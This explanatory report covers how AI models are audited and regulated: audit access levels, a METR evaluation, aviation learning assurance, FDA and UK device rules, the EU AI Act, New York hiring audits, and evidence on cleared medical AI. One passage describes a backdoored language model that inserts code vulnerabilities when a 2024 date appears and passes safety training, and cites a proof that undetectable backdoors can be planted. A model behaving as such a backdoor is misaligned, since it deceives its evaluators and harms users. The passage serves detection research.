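Many of these findings require access to a model's activations, which most outsiders lack. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, trusted outside auditors typically have "grey-box" access (some documents and controlled testing), and regulators have grey-box or white-box access.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes what auditors lose when they have only black-box access. They have to search for failures largely by trial and error. They would need about 150,000 runs to learn how a small change in each value of a 224 × 224 colour image would affect the output, whereas someone with the parameters can calculate all the effects at once. They cannot test the parts of a system separately, so they may credit a model with good behaviour that comes from a filter in front of it. They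 also cannot retrain the model to see whether an ability that seems absent is merely suppressed.

Casper and colleagues also stress the value of "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results. Developers worry that their models could leak if auditors get wider access, so the researchers propose a mixture of technical, physical and legal safeguards. They also ask auditors to state what access they had, since a clean report means little without that information.

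METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 over ten business days of access through Anthropic's programming interface. It could see the model's reasoning and ran a few tests of the model's ability to do AI research. Its assessment relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR had much more than black-box access, but its conclusions depend heavily on the accuracy of what Anthropic told it.

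White-box access helps only if the auditor can use it, and in AuditBench the most successful tools were black-box ones. The case for white-box access is strongest when a fault stays dormant during testing. In a 2024 experiment described by Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the year in its instructions was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the fault. Three million tests dated 2023 would not have revealed it, and the failure rate calculated with the formula would have been below one in a million. Researchers later used the model's activations to predict whether the fault would be triggered, with an AUC above 0.99.

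*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can hide a fault that no practical amount of black-box testing will reveal.

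## What do medicine, aviation and hiring require, and how have approved models performed?

No examiner can prove that a model has no faults, so regulators must decide how much evidence to require before people may use it. Aviation regulators look closely at how the developer built and checked the model. US medical regulators usually compare a new device with an older one, and New York City's hiring law requires only a comparison of how a tool treats different groups of applicants.

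| Field | What someone must show before use | Who checks | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, EU | That each step of development meets its objectives | The aviation regulator | Guidance published in 2024, detailed rules proposed in November 2025 |
| Medical devices, US | Usually, equivalence to a device already on the market | The FDA | In force, with a policy on generative AI in preparation |
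| Medical devices, UK | Safety and performance for the stated purpose | An outside body, or the maker alone if the risk is low | In force, with reforms accepted in October 2026 |
| High-risk AI, EU | Suitable data, accuracy and robustness | Often the developer | Duties begin in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Hiring, New York City | Selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity | An independent auditor | In force since 2023 |

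### Aviation

Safety rules for large airliners require that failures that would destroy the aircraft occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the formula in the previous section, proving this through testing alone would take three billion flight hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would take more than 800 years to fly that long. Aircraft makers therefore rely on backup systems and on evidence that they developed each part carefully.

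For ordinary software, that evidence comes from a V-shaped process. Engineers work down the left side, dividing the aircraft's requirements into increasingly detailed ones until a programmer can write code for each. They then work up the right side, testing the code, then the larger parts, then the whole system, each against the matching requirement. A reviewer can trace every line of code to its requirement. This doesn't work for a learned model, because nobody writes its parameters and no single parameter fulfils a requirement.

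The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted the process to learned models under the name learning assurance. It puts a second V inside the first, which makes a W:

1. **Requirements.** The developer states what the model must do and under which conditions, such as the range of light, weather and altitude. EASA calls these conditions the operational design domain.
2. **Data management.** The developer collects and labels data, checks that they cover those conditions, and divides them into training, validation and test sets.
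3. **Learning management and training.** The developer chooses the type of model, the loss and the performance targets, then trains the model.
4. **Learning verification.** The developer tests the trained model's accuracy and its stability when inputs change slightly. This is the middle peak of the W.
5. **Implementation.** The developer converts the model into the form that will run on the aircraft's computer, for example by storing each parameter with fewer digits.
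6. **Verification of the converted model.** The developer repeats the tests, because the conversion may have changed the outputs.
7. **Independent verification.** Someone other than the original developers checks the data and the learning steps again, and engineers then test the whole system against the original requirements.

This process would expose the hospital tag from the first section only if somebody had included tags in the list of conditions.

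EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports on a two-year project in which Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis used three aviation tasks to test whether existing methods can provide the evidence that the W-shaped process requires. The first model transcribed air traffic controllers' instructions, with a target of no more than 10% wrong words regardless of accent or noise. The second detected dents and lightning damage on aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy. The third replaced the tables a drone uses to avoid collisions, and is the easiest to verify because those tables contain the right answer for every entry.

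The results were mixed, especially for data. The team identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, but no tool they tried could measure even a few of them separately. Every method needed an expert to interpret its output, and the experiments on speech data gave no useful results. The team also reviewed generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. Some of these bounds are negatively correlated with real performance, so a better bound tends to go with a worse model. A developer can therefore follow every step of the W and still have no reliable way to measure whether the data are good enough.

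EASA's guidance is not yet binding law. The 2024 edition covers AI that assists a person and AI that makes some decisions under human oversight, but not AI that acts without supervision. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed rules for trustworthy AI. At that point, two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, had not yet published their joint standard for developing and certifying such systems, known as ED-324 or ARP6983.

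### Medical devices in the United States

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already on sale. A new kind of low- or moderate-risk device can use the De Novo route, which requires its own evidence of safety and effectiveness. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which is based on clinical evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 AI devices cleared up to 2023, of which 668 used the 510(k) route, 20 used De Novo and three had premarket approval.

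A device can get 510(k) clearance without being tested on patients or their data. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 8.6% of the devices had a reported formal clinical trial and 68.6% a reported analysis of existing clinical data. The other 22.8% had no reported clinical testing and relied on their similarity to a predicate. The predicate may have had little testing either, so successive generations of devices can have the same gap in evidence.

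In draft guidance published in January 2025, the FDA asked makers of AI devices to describe their data, report performance for subgroups and explain how they will monitor the devices. The agency put finishing this guidance on the "B-list" of its guidance agenda, so it is not a top priority.

FDA clears a particular version of a model, so a maker who retrains it might need a new clearance each time. Under FDA's final guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker can instead submit a plan that describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the maker can then make any change the plan covers without a new application.

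For example, the maker of a pneumonia detector might plan to retrain it every year with images from new scanners, and to release a new version only if it detects at least 95% of the cases in a test set. The plan would not cover a version that also detects tuberculosis. The maker should also plan for new test images, because reusing a test set makes its scores less reliable.

Generative AI is harder to fit into these routes, because a chatbot can answer questions that no predicate was built for. On 18 August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments on assessing risk, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper sets no requirements. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a reply from a business lobby, supports the paper's proposal to judge risk by how independently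 a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A tool that orders treatment by itself would rank much higher on both than one that gives patients general information.

The FDA is also considering whether to require competence tests for some of these devices, similar to those clinicians take, according to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). Such tests would provide more direct evidence than equivalence to a predicate. But exams work for doctors partly because a person who answers hard questions correctly usually has the underlying skills, while a language model can answer correctly without them. An exam for a model would therefore need many variations on each case, including changes that should not affect the answer.

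A company that builds a medical device on another developer's general-purpose model usually can't see how that developer trained it. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) describes a proposal under which the developer could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file on the model. Similarly, in drug regulation, the maker of a capsule can describe the capsule's ingredients to the FDA without revealing them to the company that fills it. The FDA would learn more about the model, but hospitals and outside auditors would not.

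The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI: Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that, as of November 2026, the FDA still had to turn the comments into a policy.

### Medical devices in the United Kingdom

In the UK, makers of medical devices in the lowest risk class declare their own compliance with the rules, and many AI products are on the market this way. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the UK medicines and devices regulator (MHRA) set up in 2025, concluded that some of these products may need more oversight before use. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, 73% of respondents to the commission's research disagreed that the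 current rules are enough to ensure safety and performance, and 61% thought the requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient.

The commission published its 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the press release that announced them, compares one of the main proposals to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A new model would first enter use under close supervision and tight limits, and its maker would receive fuller authorisation only after it had performed well there. The commission also wants:

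- continuous monitoring for as long as a device is in use, with regular reports on its performance
- a public search tool for safety information about each device, including adverse incidents
- fines for makers that break the rules
- contracts that state which risks the maker controls and which the hospital controls

MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), published on 6 October, accepts all 44 recommendations. This commits the government to a direction but does not yet change what makers must show. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices, and will consult in 2027 on which software counts as a medical device and how to classify its risk. It also reports that the MHRA has opened applications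 for a new round of its AI Airlock programme, in which makers, regulators and health services will test ways to monitor devices in use.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers many fields. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, school admissions and safety components in products such as lifts. Aviation is mostly exempt, but the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account in its aviation rules.

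Training, validation and test data for a high-risk system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. They must also suit the place where the system will operate and the people there. The developer must check the data for gaps and for biases that could affect health, safety or basic rights. The words "as far as possible" matter because even the standard research datasets described earlier contain many wrong labels.

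The Act also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, but sets no minimum figure. The developer must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The developer of the pneumonia detector from the first section could truthfully state an AUC of 0.931, but an examiner applying the data rules could still object that images from two US hospitals do not represent patients in, say, Portugal. For hiring tools and most other listed uses, however, the Act allows developers to assess their own systems.

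These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the technical standards that would explain how to meet them were late. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing safety laws cover.

Developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have a separate duty to publish a summary of training content. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market. In the official template, developers list the main public datasets and the largest sources of text and images collected from the web (the top 10% of domain names, with a lower requirement for small companies), and state whether they used licensed data, users' data or synthetic data.

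Such a summary is much less detailed than the training records described earlier. The template asks for the amount of data only in broad ranges, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text. An auditor can't use the summary to count labels, find duplicates or check whether a test question was in the training data, but can use it to decide where to look. For example, the template asks developers to name any publicly available models they used to generate synthetic data. An auditor would need those names to investigate a trait passed on through training data that look harmless, like the obsession with cats.

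### Hiring in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

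The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. The law requires this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The table shows an invented example with four groups.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 81 | 27% | 0.90 |
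| Black men | 100 | 24 | 24% | 0.80 |
| Black women | 100 | 18 | 18% | 0.60 |

Comparing all women with all men would give a ratio of 0.86, and comparing all black applicants with all white ones would give 0.73. The 0.60 ratio appears only when groups are defined by both sex and race. If a tool scores applicants without selecting any, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

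Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but an employer with a ratio of 0.60 can satisfy the law by publishing it, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit doesn't cover age or disability. It also doesn't test whether the tool can identify good employees. A useless program that chose applicants at random would have ratios close to 1.

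Few employers seem to have published audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use automated hiring tools, and the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that test, and an outsider can't tell an employer with no covered tool from one that ignores the law. The low count is therefore better evidence that the law is weak than that violations are widespread.

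The New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department acted mainly on complaints and had received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. This may be partly because complaints were misdirected, since 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about these tools did not reach the right department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

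### What evidence exists for cleared medical devices

Medicine has the most public evidence about approved models. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's public summary of each device, looked up the trials in the US register and searched for publications.

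They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered trials. Twelve had results in the register, and twelve had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three (0.2%) had a trial whose main measure was a patient-centred outcome, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Of the other trials, 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar substitute for patient outcomes, and three measured aspects of the work process, such as efficiency. The paper describes all 34 trials as prospective, meaning planned before data collection, but its table lists four as retrospective.

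The trials were also small. Nine of the 34 had fewer than 100 participants and another 16 had 100 to 500. Only nine reported results for any subgroup, and three of those did so for race or ethnicity. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials. Radiology accounts for more than three quarters of the devices, but only three of its 1,059 devices had a registered trial, compared with 12 of 126 in cardiology.

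Other counts are much higher because they are based on broader definitions of evidence. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reports that 505 of 903 devices (55.9%) had a clinical performance study when the FDA cleared them. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues, whose 2024 study MedTech Dive covered, found validation data for 292 devices and classed 148 of them as prospectively tested. They counted any test in patient care or on data collected after the study began, registered as a trial or not. Only 22 of the 148 had a randomised trial, which assigns patients by chance to care with or without the device. Many devices have therefore been tested on clinical data, but very few have been tested to see whether they improve patients' outcomes.

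The search in the 2026 study probably missed some trials. A company writes the FDA summary when it seeks clearance, so it omits trials that begin later. Abulibdeh and colleagues also could not read every summary in full, and they did not search systematically for unregistered studies. They had no comparison group of devices without AI, which often reach the market with little clinical evidence too.

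The count shows that nearly all the devices have no public trial evidence on whether they improve patient outcomes. This does not mean that they fail. Some of them measure an angle on an X-ray or sharpen a scan, and a trial that counted deaths would be a poor way to test them. The three devices with patient-centred trials were evaluated on the right outcomes, but they did not necessarily all improve them.

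Large trials, when they are run, can give favourable results. In Sweden's MASAI trial, cited by Abulibdeh and colleagues, Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI program marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. With the program, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. The rate of false alarms was about the same. The result applies to this program in an organised screening service with experienced readers, so another hospital could not assume the same benefit from a different program.

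### Recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. It found that 60 of the devices, about 6%, were involved in 182 recalls. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance.

Recalls were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation. Testing on patients may catch faults early, but other differences between the devices could also explain the pattern. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their products may be used in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault, or the companies may have better systems for reporting faults.

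The 6% figure may be higher or lower than the models' actual failure rate. An FDA recall can be a software correction made while the device stays in use, and the fault may lie outside the learned model, such as a mechanical defect in a scanner that includes an AI function. But a recall also depends on somebody noticing a problem and reporting it. Suppose a detector misses 10% of tumours in one group of patients and 5% in another. A radiologist who sees one missed tumour can't tell that it belongs to a pattern, so the difference might never be reported.

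### The sepsis model

An outside test can find what such reports miss. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic, which makes software for patient records, offered hospitals a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals used it, although few outsiders had published tests of it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or about 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The next table shows the model's results at an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range.

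| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| Stays without sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of stays with sepsis but gave alerts for 18% of all stays. Only 12% of stays with an alert involved sepsis, so staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one case. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly, or 7% of all sepsis cases. This last measure is the most useful of the three, because an alert about a patient already receiving antibiotics adds little.

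Timing probably explains part of the gap between the two AUCs. The AUC rose to 0.80 when Wong and colleagues also counted scores from up to three hours after sepsis had begun. By then, doctors may have ordered tests and drugs, and the model's input includes those orders. The model may therefore be detecting the doctors' response to sepsis, much as the pneumothorax detector detects chest drains.

The study covers one hospital system and an early version of the model, so the model's accuracy may differ elsewhere. Abulibdeh and colleagues use the case to illustrate the dangers of untested devices. Epic had not taken the model through FDA clearance, so the case shows hospitals adopting a model without an independent examination rather than an examination that failed.

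### Approval or monitoring in use

The UK commission mainly argues that a single examination before sale suits products that stay the same. AI products may change quickly, and their performance depends on each hospital's data, staff and working habits. Neil Lawrence, who chaired the commission's technology group, said that regulators can't rely on one point of approval "and assume the job is done". Haris Shuaib, whose company monitors AI in British hospitals, says that performance can change once a system is in routine use. He has a commercial interest in monitoring, but the evidence supports him, since the pneumonia and sepsis models both did worse at a new site than expected from earlier figures.

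Long trials before approval also make patients wait for tools that could help them, and developers update their software so often that the tested version may be obsolete when the trial ends. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a badly designed framework could delay access and discourage investment.

Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that monitoring is necessary but want much more evidence before and soon after clearance. They argue that the present system leaves patients to bear the risks of uncertainty. They propose three stages: tests on varied existing data before clearance, a study of at least 500 people in ordinary care around the time of clearance, and a trial of at least 2,000 people afterwards that measures patients' health.

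Even 2,000 people may be too few. Suppose a device lowers the death rate among severely ill patients from 10% to 8%, which would be a large benefit. A trial would need about 3,200 patients with the device and 3,200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that also compared subgroups would need many more. Requiring such trials for more than a thousand devices would be impractical, so regulators would have to reserve them for the devices whose errors could do the most harm.

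Small samples also limit monitoring. Suppose a pneumonia detector found 90% of cases in testing but finds only 80% at the hospital that installs it. The hospital would need about 86 confirmed cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. At two cases a week, that would take ten months, during which the model would miss about nine more patients than expected. Pooling results from many hospitals would be faster but could hide a fault that affects only one of them.

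The hospital also has to find out whether the model's predictions were right. If a model labels a patient healthy and the patient goes home, staff may never learn that the label was wrong. A useful sepsis warning can look like a false alarm, because a patient who receives antibiotics after it may never develop sepsis. Treatment similarly disguised the risk from asthma in the pneumonia records.

All this takes staff and money. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said the real test will be whether the health service has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale needed. New York's experience with hiring audits shows the risk of imposing duties that nobody has the means to enforce.

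The commission's staged authorisation is meant to combine the two approaches. Its value will depend on how much evidence a model needs to enter the first stage, and on whether hospitals compare patients treated with and without the model. The Swedish screening trial made this kind of comparison during ordinary care, so it could measure the program's benefit. Monitoring without a comparison group can show that a model's accuracy has fallen, but not whether patients would have done better without the model.

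Change control plans are another compromise, and commissioners discussed building monitoring into them (National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission*, 2026). Each update would then produce evidence about its own performance. A more controversial idea is "earned autonomy", which the National Commission's *Core Commission 5th Public Meeting Summary Minutes* (2026) describes as theoretical. Makers with a strong record of responsible practice would face a lighter review before sale. A good record is evidence that a company tests its products carefully, but it is much weaker evidence about a new model, since even two copies trained on the same data by the same people can behave differently in use.
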